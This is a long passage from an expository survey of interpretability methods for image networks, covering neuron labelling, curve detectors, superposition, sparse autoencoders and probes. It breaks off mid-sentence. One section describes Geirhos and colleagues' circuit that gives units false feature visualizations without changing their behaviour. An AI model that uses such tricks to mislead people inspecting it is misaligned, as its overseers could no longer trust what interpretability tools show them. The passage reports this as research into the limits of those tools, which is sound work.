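Bau, Zhou and colleagues, in *Network Dissection* (2017), replaced the researcher's judgement with a score. They merged several collections of images into one, called Broden, whose labels mark which pixels belong to a dog, a leg, a patch of metal or the colour black. For each unit, they computed its activation map for every image and found the threshold that the map exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. They then enlarged each map to the size of the labels and kept only the region above the threshold, which is the unit's mask. The last step compares the mask M with the labelled region L for each of 1,197 concepts, by dividing the area they share by the area that either covers, summed over the images:

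IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its highest intersection over union (IoU) score exceeded 0.04, and gave it the label that had that score.

Suppose the images contain one million pixels, of which the unit's mask covers 5,000 and dogs cover 19,000. If 4,000 pixels belong to both, the union is 5,000 + 19,000 − 4,000 = 20,000 pixels, and the IoU is 4,000/20,000 = 0.2. This is a strong result, because 4,000 of the mask's 5,000 pixels lie on dogs, whereas only about 95 would by chance. The threshold keeps the mask so small that even a mask entirely on dogs would score only 5,000/19,000 ≈ 0.26.

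Now suppose dogs cover only 1,000 pixels and the mask includes all of them. The IoU is again 0.2 (1,000/5,000), but four-fifths of the mask lies outside the dogs. The unit might respond to any furry animal.

A score of 0.2 for "dog" therefore shows that the unit's strongest activations coincide with dogs much more often than they would by chance. It doesn't show whether the unit responds to dogs, fur or snouts, and it ignores the 99.5% of positions below the threshold. The label also has to come from the list, and the method avoids the disjunction problem only because the list leaves out rival labels such as "horse or cow at night". The horse unit could therefore be labelled "horse" even if many cows excite it.

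Bau and colleagues checked their labels against human judgement using a version of AlexNet, an earlier convolutional network, trained to classify scenes. For each unit, raters saw 15 images with the patches that most excited it highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of the patches. Among units that people found interpretable, raters accepted the automatic label for 37% in the lowest layer and 71% in the highest. They accepted labels written by people for 82% and 91% in the same layers. The automatic labels probably did poorly in the lowest layer because Broden contains few colours and textures.

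A further experiment tested whether single units are special. Suppose one unit, with activation a₁, responds to dogs and another, with activation a₂, responds to cars. Rotating the axes of activation space by 45 degrees replaces these activations with (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₂ − a₁)/√2. The first rises for both dogs and cars, so neither label fits it well. But the rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it and compute the same scores.

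Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation of this kind to all 256 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. If concepts lay along most directions, rotation would have changed which concepts had detectors but not how many concepts had them. Training must therefore have aligned some concepts with single units. But the experiment compared units only with random directions, so a carefully chosen direction might still fit a concept better than any unit.

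### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The best evidence that a unit detects what its label suggests comes from InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of units in one of its early layers that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

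Feature visualization produces curves for these units, and the photographs that excite them most contain curves at the expected orientation. In follow-up work the same year, the group sorted over 800 image patches by hand for one of the units, without seeing its activations. The patches with strong activations were almost all curves, but weak activations are much more common. When the group weighted each patch by how much it contributes to the unit's average activation, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They suspect that much of the remainder consists of faint curves that the person sorting the patches missed, and closer inspection of some patches revealed such curves. Even so, the label fits the unit's strongest responses much better than its typical ones.

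Photographs don't come with a measured radius or orientation, so the group also drew curves. This method comes from neuroscience, where experimenters show an animal lines at many angles and plot a neuron's response against the angle to get its tuning curve. The drawn curves raised activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The units still responded when the colour, brightness or radius changed, but they did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. When the group rotated photographs that excited one unit, its activation gradually fell while the activation of the unit with the next orientation rose. The responses were somewhat fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

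The group then examined the weights to see how the network computes these responses. The previous layer contains simpler curve detectors, and a 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each one to each full detector. When the two detectors prefer similar orientations, the positive weights lie along an arc, so the full detector sums evidence for small pieces of curve along the path of a larger curve. When they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve bending the wrong way lowers the activation. Full detectors for other orientations have the same pattern of weights, rotated to match.

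The outgoing connections fit this account too, since units in the next layer combine curve detectors into circles, spirals and curved surfaces. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, also set the weights of a small network by hand, using only their understanding of the mechanism. Its artificial curve units and the natural ones responded similarly to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations.

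The weights show how a unit detects curves, which the list of images that excite it does not. Sharp angles weakly excite a curve detector. A mechanism for finding curves would respond this way, because an angle contains short stretches that line up with parts of the arc. The response is then a by-product of detecting curves and gives no reason to say that the unit represents "curve or angle". Olah and colleagues concede that their arguments don't rule out some rare second kind of image that also excites these units, and that they don't understand the role of many of the smaller weights.

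Curves are also an unusually favourable case. A curve is a pattern in the image, so the distal object and the proximal pattern hardly differ. A few lines of code can draw curves of every radius, but nobody can generate images of every possible horse. Labelling becomes harder just one layer later, where one unit looks like a detector of upward curves with puzzling responses at two other angles. In photographs, it fires for the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the group prefers to call it a detector of tilted circles, though they present the choice between abstract shape and object as a judgement call.

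The ten curve detectors leave gaps in the range of orientations. The group partly explained these gaps by pointing to other units that respond to curves in two directions. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) found additional curve detectors in the gaps using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activation vectors as sums of learned directions. Inspecting units one at a time would not have revealed these detectors. InceptionV1 also contains units with no single good label, including one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

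### When a visualization misleads

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's visualization can have nothing to do with its response to photographs. They took a unit F in the last layer of InceptionV1 that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to something else, such as doughnuts. They then trained a classifier E to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by feature visualization. The two kinds of image look so different that E was right 99.5% of the time. With k as a very large number, the rest of the circuit amounts to

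B = max(0, D − kE)
C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F, which means the new unit A responds to feathers. During feature visualization, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D, and the procedure draws a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer a false visualization in this way, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In one version, the visualizations showed the Mona Lisa. The researchers also used a different method, which needs no classifier, to make the visualizations of all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical without any loss of accuracy.

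Ordinary networks contain no such circuit, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that sabotage may be rare. They therefore looked for a similar split in the unmodified InceptionV1. If a visualization of the "cat" output explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the preceding layers as a photograph of a cat. They measured the similarity between activation vectors on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs from the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs from different categories, such as a cat and a pizza. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, and the similarity increased only in the last third.

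This result is more worrying than the sabotage because nobody produced it deliberately. However, it concerns output units, which come after many layers. A curve detector is only a few layers from the pixels, and its visualization is consistent with its weights and with its responses to drawn curves and photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any visualization of this type can guarantee. Suppose a researcher knows the image that excites a unit most, the image that excites it least, and the activation for each, say 10 and 0. Guessing 5 for every other image will be off by at most 5. For neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two images guarantees a better prediction. Two units could have identical visualizations, both peaking at 10 for the same picture of a horse, while one gives 9 for a cow at night and the other gives 0. The few exceptions include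 units that never change and units that vary linearly with a single input, neither of which describes a useful unit with 150,528 inputs.

The theorem shows that a visualization is only as good as the assumption that the unit responds less to images the less they resemble the visualization. It covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that visualizations usually mislead. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and combining it with photographs. But they note that someone with access to the network can also manipulate which photographs excite the unit most.

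Geirhos and colleagues cite four studies, published between 2020 and 2024, as evidence that people often struggle to make sense of visualizations, which is another reason for caution. Newer visualizations are easier to read. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate how well a visualization matched a category name, to compare visualizations of inner units with the photographs that excite those units, and to describe visualizations in their own words. VITAL, a newer method, did best on all three tasks. But the comparison with photographs favours VITAL because it starts from those photographs. None of the tasks asked people to predict whether a new image would excite the unit, which they may be unable to do even if they can name what the visualization shows.

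### Automated labels and their accuracy

A network with thousands of units in every layer has too many to label by hand. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automate the work with CLIP, which represents images and text as vectors in the same space. Their method takes about 30 of the images that excite a unit most and crops each one to the region responsible. CLIP converts the crops to vectors, and their average represents the unit. CLIP also converts a list of candidate words to vectors. The method labels the unit with the word whose vector points in the most similar direction, or leaves it unlabelled if none is similar enough. An engineer can also type a word and find the units whose vectors are closest to that word's.

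SemanticLens uses one image network, such as CLIP, to interpret another. If CLIP associates horses with fields, a unit that responds to fields may get the label "horse". Another weakness, shared with most earlier methods, is that SemanticLens considers only the images that excite a unit most. If a unit's top 30 images all show horses, the label "animal" fits them all, even if the unit doesn't respond to most animals. The label "horse" also fits, even if the unit responds half as strongly to a thousand images of cows.

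Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured how well labels match a unit's whole range of responses. They recorded the unit's activation for every image in ImageNet's validation set and computed the correlation between activation and the presence of the labelled property. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none. If we count firing as yes or no, the imaginary horse unit would score 0.83 for "horse", even though it also fires for 40 cows.

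Asking people to check every image would have cost about $600 per label. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced this to 72 cents by showing raters mostly images likely to affect the correlation and correcting for the resulting bias. Two raters checked 90 images for each label. Since raters were wrong about 13% of the time, a statistical model combined their answers with a prediction from SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP. The study covered 100 random units in a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer, with labels from Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect, MAIA, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect. The averages below combine both networks and two versions of the statistical model, one without SigLIP's predictions.

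| Method | How it finds a label | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits a concept to the whole range of activations | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches activations to concepts using CLIP | 0.16 |
| MAIA | A language model inspects, generates and edits images | 0.12 |
| INVERT | Picks the category that best separates high from low activations | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Language models describe the top images | 0.12 |

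These figures are low, since a correlation of 0.19 means that the label accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the unit's activation. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a property that is either present or absent can't match an activation that varies by degree, and raters' errors lower the correlation further. But the gap between 0.19 and the horse unit's 0.83 is too large for these two causes to explain fully, so typical labels for late units describe only a small part of what the units do.

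The two methods that rely on language models did no better than simpler ones, although they sometimes produced very accurate descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these methods produce labels that are too specific, because they describe the top images in detail and miss the weaker responses, and that the quality of the labels varies more from unit to unit. The language models tested were GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.1, so stronger ones might do better, but looking only at the top images would still be a problem.

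Labelling methods have improved since 2017. When the same study used SigLIP in place of human raters, a later version of Network Dissection scored 0.12 on ResNet-50 and 0.03 on the vision transformer, while Linear Explanations scored 0.24 and 0.30. Broden lacks many of the animal species that late units in ImageNet networks respond to. Network Dissection also needs an activation map, but each transformer unit in the test produces a single number, so the researchers had to spread that number across a grid. We can learn little from this comparison about the early layers, where Broden's colours and textures are more relevant.

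Other papers try different ways to improve the labels. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to revise labels over several rounds, without additional training. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether a model that can read images writes better labels when it also receives contrasting examples, using ordinary photographs and pictures of skin lesions. Contrasting examples address a weakness of relying on top images alone. If the horse unit doesn't respond to a zebra or a cow, that is a reason to label it "horse" rather than "animal".

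Another way to fit a unit better is to allow it more than one label. Linear Explanations can describe a unit as, for example, 3 × dog + 2 × cat. In the SigLIP comparison, the correlation for a version that uses ImageNet's category names rose from 0.18 to 0.29 on ResNet-50 when it could use several concepts per unit (just over four on average). Some of these units may respond to several unrelated things, and for those the longer description is the accurate one. But a longer list nearly always fits better, just as "horse or cow at night" fitted the horse unit better than "horse" did, so a higher correlation alone doesn't show that the added concepts are part of what the unit represents.

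## Directions and sparse features: when single units are not the carriers

Unit 4e:55, in the later part of InceptionV1, fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A unit like this, which responds to several unrelated kinds of input, is polysemantic. Olah and colleagues reject the explanation that the three share some subtle shape, because feature visualization for the unit produces eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, but nothing common to all three.

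If the unit represents anything on its own, its content seems to be "cat face, cat leg or car front". With the horse unit, it was natural to call the cows at night errors, but here neither the cats nor the cars look like the mistake. The unit may also not be a vehicle at all. The layer as a whole may separate cats from cars even though this unit doesn't, in which case the vehicles are directions that run through many units. In practice, units with several meanings also make weights hard to interpret. If one unit with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, and a researcher can't tell from the weight which of them the network needs.

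### Freiesleben's case against single units

The philosopher Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, doubts that individual units carry concepts, even when they seem to. He accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts, along with others that people don't use. Networks trained on one set of images can be adapted to a new task with little extra data, which would be hard to explain if they had learned only the quirks of the first set. Researchers have also found directions in activation space that separate, for example, red images from others, and moving the activations along such a direction changes how strongly a network predicts "fire engine". Freiesleben finds the evidence that single units carry concepts much weaker than this evidence about directions.

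Freiesleben sets two conditions for a part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active when the concept applies (coactivation), and removing or altering the part must remove or alter the concept's role in the prediction (functional role). He applies both to the results of Network Dissection. Even the best examples had an overlap score of about 0.3, and in ResNet only a small fraction of units passed the lenient threshold of 0.04. Only about a quarter of the labelled concepts matched any unit, while "airplane" matched as many as 37. In follow-up work, removing units reduced performance on a class by about 8% on average, with one extreme case of 50%. Leavitt and Morcos, whom Freiesleben also cites, added a term to training that discouraged units from responding selectively to particular classes. This could raise accuracy, while encouraging selectivity lowered it.

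The overlap scores are weaker evidence than Freiesleben takes them to be, because Network Dissection's masks are so small that a score of 0.3 can be close to the maximum. The removal results are harder to dismiss, although a network with 37 airplane units may lose little when one is removed because 36 remain. Freiesleben conjectures that removing all 37 would also do little harm. The selectivity experiments show that a network can do without selective units, but they don't show whether ordinary networks use the ones they have.

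Olah and colleagues defend the opposite view, citing what they describe as thousands of hours spent studying units. They believe that the typical unit is understandable, or if it isn't, that some other direction is. One example is a family of units that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, and seem to help the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers had no such concept in mind before they found these units, so they are less likely to have read a familiar concept into ambiguous pictures, which is Freiesleben's worry.

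Olah and colleagues and Freiesleben disagree only about how often a single unit is enough to represent a concept. Olah and colleagues officially claim that features are directions, with single units as a convenient special case, and Freiesleben's conditions also allow a combination of units to represent a concept. The curve detectors are good evidence for Olah and colleagues. For later units, the polysemantic examples and the low accuracy of labels favour Freiesleben.

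### More features than units

A unit can be polysemantic because the network's directions do not line up with its units, as with the dog and car units after a rotation. The two directions are still perpendicular, so a later layer can read each without interference from the other. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes this case from superposition, in which the directions overlap. Directions must overlap when a layer stores more features than it has units, because a space of m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions.

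The smallest interesting example has two units and three features. Suppose the features stand for fur, wheels and feathers, and their directions point 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activation vector is the sum of the directions for the features in the image. To read a feature, a later layer computes how far the activation vector lies along that feature's direction, then rectifies the result by setting negative values to zero.

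| In the image | Activation vector | Readings for fur, wheels, feathers | After rectification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Fur and wheels | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Fur, wheels and feathers | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only fur is present, the interference is negative and rectification removes it, so the reading is exact. When fur and wheels are present together, the right two features are active but at half strength. When all three are present, the directions cancel. The activation vector is then the same as for an image with none of them, and no later layer could tell the two apart, however complicated it was. Neither unit has a simple label. The first rises for fur and falls for wheels and feathers, while the second rises for wheels and falls for feathers. (Units in this example can have negative activations, unlike those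 of GoogLeNet after rectification.)

The value of this arrangement depends on how often the properties occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of images, about one in a hundred of the images that contain any of them will contain two or more. If each appears in half of all images, the figure is four in seven. Larger layers also have much less interference. In a layer of 1,024 units, two randomly chosen directions typically overlap by about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in the example. Such a layer could hold many thousands of features, but only if few are active at once, because the small overlaps add up.

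Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that training can produce such arrangements. Their small networks stored more features as the features became rarer, and the features' directions formed regular shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedra. They warned that this regularity might be specific to their toy model. The experiment makes superposition a plausible explanation for 4e:55 but doesn't show that this explanation is correct.

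Superposition also suggests a reason to treat some responses as errors. If a network's directions for cat faces and car fronts overlap slightly, a car front will raise the reading for cat faces a little. That response is a side effect of storing many features in a small space, so it is no reason to say that the cat-face direction also represents cars. Some researchers suspect that such interference also helps adversarial images fool networks.

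### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

In the example, the directions were given. In a trained network they are unknown, and a sparse autoencoder estimates them from a large collection of activation vectors. It approximates each vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction, and fᵢ(x) is the activation of the corresponding feature. The set of directions is called a dictionary, and it usually contains several times as many directions as the layer has units.

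The autoencoder has two steps. The encoder computes every feature's activation from x with a weighted sum followed by rectification, fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ). The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation and adds everything up to get the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the e's, c's, d's and b to reduce

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

while the image network's own weights stay fixed. The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original vector. On its own it would leave the directions almost completely open, since countless sets of directions can reconstruct the same vectors. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which adds a cost for every active feature in proportion to its activation. A larger λ gives fewer or weaker activations and usually a worse reconstruction. Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest activations for each input.

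Researchers name sparse features by looking at the images that activate them, just as they do for units, so the same labelling difficulties arise. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a dictionary of 8,192 directions on a 768-channel layer of an aircraft classifier. The dictionary accounted for 99.8% of the variance in the activations. Sharma named features from the 50 image patches that activated each one most strongly. One feature responded mainly to rear landing gear and sometimes to engines, but only on the Boeing 737. Another responded mainly to the housings under the wing flaps, but also to various parts of the fuselage. Both were among eight features that Sharma had picked partly because they were easy to interpret, so even a nearly perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each feature has one meaning.

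Gorton took more care with weak responses in the 2024 study that found missing curve detectors in InceptionV1, labelling features from images sampled at ten levels of activation, from near zero to the maximum. Gorton trained autoencoders on the network's first five main layers, with dictionaries two to eight times the size of the layer or branch. One unit that the earlier researchers could not categorise split into features for brightness gradients in several orientations, colour contrast and more complex striped patterns. Another unit, which responded to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur.

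The most revealing case was a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two single-curve features and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the single-curve features grew, as one would expect if the unit were a mixture of two features. But the result also depended on the penalty Gorton chose. Gorton describes the work as a very early report based on examples, and more systematic tests have followed.

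### Tests on image networks

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse features correspond to categories that people already recognise. They used WordNet, a hierarchy in which corgis fall under dogs, and dogs under larger groups of animals. For each feature in DINOv2, a vision transformer, they listed the ImageNet categories that activate it and found the smallest WordNet group that contains them all. The feature's score is the proportion of that group's categories that activate it, so a feature that activates for every kind of whale and nothing else scores 1.

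Across DINOv2's 40 layers, 479 of the 491,520 sparse features scored above 0.99. Only 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the 61,440 original units did. A feature that responds to a single category scores 1 automatically, but one late layer had 90 features that each completely covered a group of several categories, such as sharks and rays, woodwind instruments, or warships. The autoencoders clearly found something that random directions don't capture. But fewer than one in a thousand sparse features passed the test, so we can conclude little about the rest.

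Random directions are also a fairly easy baseline to beat. Korznikov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, used a harder one. They trained sparse autoencoders whose directions could hardly move from their random starting points, while the rest of the autoencoder could adapt. These scored close to fully trained autoencoders on several standard evaluations. The evidence comes mostly from language models, and the two kinds still differ on some tests of control over a particular task. Even so, a good score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the network's own directions unless a baseline like this one fails the same test.

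Olson and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the sparse features instead of the original activations. For DINOv2, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 83.8% on ordinary photographs and from 58.2% to 61.8% on a set of difficult photographs, but fell from 75.2% to 66.3% on paintings, cartoons and other artistic images. For ResNet, accuracy fell on all five image collections. Sparse features thus preserve most of the information needed to classify photographs, but can lose information that matters for unfamiliar kinds of image.

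Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability more widely in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They combined three types of sparse autoencoder with three image networks and three collections of photographs, which gave 27 dictionaries. They divided each photograph into a 4 by 4 grid and had one model describe every square. For a given feature, a language model read the descriptions and activations for five strongly activating images and proposed what the feature responds to. It then used that explanation to predict the activations for five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The feature's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

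All 27 dictionaries reconstructed the activations well, accounting for 89% to 99% of the variance, but their average interpretability scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Most measures of dictionary quality were at best moderately correlated with one another. The sparser dictionaries had directions that overlapped more, contrary to the usual form of the linear representation hypothesis, under which sparse activations should go together with nearly perpendicular directions.

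These results undermine the assumption that a good reconstruction yields understandable features, but they are not strong evidence against the hypothesis itself. In one type of autoencoder, about half of the features were active for a typical patch, which is hardly sparse. The sparsest type, with less than 1% active, had scores between 0.28 and 0.43. The method also depends on captions, which lose visual detail, so a feature for curves at a particular angle might get a low score however precise it was. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that the captions and the language model could partly explain the low scores. The language model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with those of human participants, but this comparison used only 14 images and two features, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

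Low scores may also be due to the design of the autoencoder. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, judge a dictionary by two criteria. Fidelity is the proportion of variance that it reconstructs. Stability measures whether its directions are distinct enough for each vector to have only one sparse decomposition. If at most K features are active at once and the largest overlap between two directions is μ, uniqueness is guaranteed when

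μ < 1/(2K − 1)

The three directions in the earlier example overlap by 0.5, which is below the limit of 1 for K = 1 but above the limit of 1/3 for K = 2, so the guarantee covers images with one property but not images with two. Hu and colleagues measure overlap with a modified inner product, which gives the same result here. Real dictionaries seldom meet the condition for every pair of directions and every input, so the stability score is the highest quantile at which they do.

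Single units have high fidelity almost by definition, since a list of their activations is the activation vector. But in the language models that Hu and colleagues tested, units had low stability, and existing dictionaries were more stable but somewhat less faithful. A new autoencoder, in which a feature is active only when its value passes a learned positive or negative threshold, did better on both criteria. The evidence from images comes from two networks that generate pictures. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, the new autoencoder reached a fidelity of 0.86 and a stability of 0.99, compared with 0.64 and 0.73 for the basic type described above. In FLUX.2, the figures were 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.81 and 0.82.

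More stable dictionaries also tended to have features with more consistent meanings. The rank correlation was 0.71 across 40 combinations of data, network and autoencoder, and 0.95 across the ten that involved image generation. Stability here means that a given dictionary decomposes each vector in only one way. Two dictionaries trained from different random starts could both be perfectly stable and still contain different features.

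### Whether there is a fact about which features a network has

Dictionaries disagree partly because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network has one direction for animals and a perpendicular one for horses, and an image of a horse activates both with strength 1. A dictionary with exactly these two directions reconstructs the horse's activation vector at a penalty of 2λ. Another dictionary keeps the animal direction but replaces the horse direction with the sum of the two. It can reconstruct the same vector using only the new direction, at a penalty of λ, so its animal feature does not activate for horses. (If every direction must have length one, the penalty is about 1.4λ, which is still lower.) Both dictionaries reconstruct every image's activation vector perfectly, but training favours the second, whose "animal" feature means something like "animal other than a horse". A researcher who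 looked only at the images that activate this feature would see a variety of animals and might not notice that horses were missing.

Chanin and colleagues analysed this effect, which they called absorption, and found an example in a language model. A feature for words beginning with S failed to respond to "short" because a feature for that particular word responded instead. In their wider tests, absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

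Training can also split a feature that has no finer parts. Makelov and colleagues generated artificial data from two clusters in a 100-dimensional space, so the correct number of features was two. Over a wide range of penalties, a random dictionary of 1,000 directions had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary with two. A dictionary that is too small tends instead to merge features that often occur together.

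There may be no size between these extremes at which the dictionary contains the real features and nothing else. Leask and colleagues tested whether any dictionary is complete and whether its features are indivisible, mostly using language models. They took the features of a larger dictionary that resembled nothing in a smaller one and added them to the smaller one. The reconstruction error fell by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. But features of the larger dictionary could be broken down into others, so they weren't basic units. Shi and colleagues add that the random starting point also affects which features reappear, although some studies find that the space spanned by a group of directions is stable even when the individual directions are not.

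This last finding suggests that whether the layer encodes the orientation of curves may not depend on the dictionary, but there may be no fact about how many features it uses to do so. Curves can have any orientation, so a dictionary might cover the full circle with 10 features or with 40. Gorton found curve features beyond InceptionV1's curve units, but this doesn't show that the network has some correct number of curve detectors.

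Absorption is different because the boundary of the "animal" feature depends on the penalty λ, and nothing in the image network corresponds to λ. If a small change in λ decides whether the feature covers horses, then its exact content is a property of the dictionary, and it would be misleading to cite it as evidence that the network distinguishes horses from animals. Not every claim about sparse features is arbitrary, though. A direction that reappears in dictionaries with different sizes, penalties and random starts is much more likely to be something the network has than one that appears only once.

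Hu and colleagues give a more general reason for doubt. One could multiply all the activation vectors in a layer by an invertible matrix and have the rest of the network undo the multiplication. The network would then give the same output for every image, but the directions and the angles between them would change. A network's outputs alone therefore can't determine its directions. In InceptionV1, however, rectification acts on each unit separately, so the network's mechanism treats the axes that correspond to units differently from other directions. The rotation experiment in Network Dissection also suggests that training aligns some directions with units.

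A deflationist such as Egan doesn't need to find the one correct dictionary. An engineer can use a coarse one to explain why the network recognises animals and a finer one to explain why it confuses two breeds of dog. Defenders of theories that base content on function do need to identify which internal state has the function, but they can consider how later layers use the activations. The autoencoders described here learn only to reconstruct a layer, so two dictionaries can do equally well even if the next layer responds to the directions in one and not to those in the other. Gorton's double-curve unit could be one vehicle or a mixture of two, and the answer may depend on whether later units treat the two orientations differently.

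## Information that can be read out and information the network uses

A layer may contain information that a researcher can read out but that has no effect on the network's output. Suppose a layer has two units. The activation a₁ measures how horse-like the animal in a photograph looks, and a₂ is 1 if the photograph shows grass and 0 if it doesn't. The network computes its score for "horse" as s = 2a₁.

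| Photograph | a₁ | a₂ | Score for "horse" | Score with a₂ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse on grass | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Horse on sand | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Cow on grass | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Empty beach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An observer can tell from a₂ without error whether there is grass. Yet deleting a₂ doesn't change the horse score, so the layer carries information about grass that the horse score doesn't use. A score for "meadow" might use it, so a claim about use has to specify the output.

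### Linear probes

In a real network, information about grass would probably be spread over many units. To look for it, researchers train a linear probe. They collect photographs with and without grass, run them through the network while its weights stay frozen, and record the activation vector a for each one. The probe computes

p = σ(w·a + c)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and p is the predicted probability of grass. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant c until p is high for photographs with grass and low for the others. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on new photographs.

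A probe must be tested on new photographs because a linear classifier in a space of d dimensions can separate d + 1 points however they are labelled, unless the points have some special arrangement, such as all lying on one line. A probe on GoogLeNet's 1,024 averages could therefore fit coin-flip labels for 1,000 photographs perfectly and still do no better than chance on new ones. Its accuracy must also be compared with a baseline, since a probe that always outputs "no" is right 90% of the time if only a tenth of the photographs show grass.

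High accuracy on new photographs may depend more on what the probe computes than on what the network computes. The network computes every activation from the pixels, so no layer contains information that the pixels lack, and a powerful enough probe could recognise grass from the pixels alone. For example, suppose a property is present when exactly one of two units is active. No linear probe can read this from the four combinations (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A probe with one extra layer can, by computing max(0, a₁ − a₂) + max(0, a₂ − a₁), but the probe is then comparing the two units, and perhaps nothing in the network does so. Researchers keep probes linear to limit how much the probe itself can compute.

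A control task measures how much a probe can learn by itself. The researcher keeps the same photographs and the same kind of probe but replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones, for example by flipping a coin for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and giving every photograph in a category the same result. Nothing in training would lead the network to encode these coin flips. Suppose the probe reaches 92% accuracy for grass. If it also reaches 90% for the coin flips, it can learn almost any grouping of categories from this layer, and the result for grass means little. If it reaches only 55% for the coin flips, the layer's activations are probably organised in a way that makes grass easy to read out. But a control task can't show that the network uses the information, since a probe for grass would pass any such test in the toy case.

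Linear probes are somewhat relevant to what a network uses, because each unit in the next layer also begins by computing a weighted sum, so it could in principle read whatever a linear probe can. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, neuroscientists often reason the same way about the brain, although some think the standard of linear readability is too permissive and others think it is needlessly strict.

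Probes are most informative when researchers compare many of them. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* describes training a separate probe at every depth of AlphaZero, a chess-playing network, and at many stages of its training, to find where and when each chess concept becomes readable. One target was the "threats" score that the chess program Stockfish 8 assigns to a position. As AlphaZero improved, the probes predicted this score more accurately at first, then less accurately. AlphaZero may have developed a different notion of threat, or it may have stored the old one in a form that a linear probe can't read, and the probes' accuracy doesn't show which.

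### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, connected the probe to the network's output. To test whether stripes matter for the category "zebra", a user collects photographs of striped things (as few as 30 in some experiments) and a set of random photographs. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activation vectors. The concept activation vector v has length one and points at right angles to the boundary, towards the striped examples. For a photograph x with activations a(x), the sensitivity of the zebra score h to stripes is

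S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

This is the rate at which the score would rise if the activation vector moved a tiny distance in the direction v. Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, computes the share of zebra photographs for which this rate is positive:

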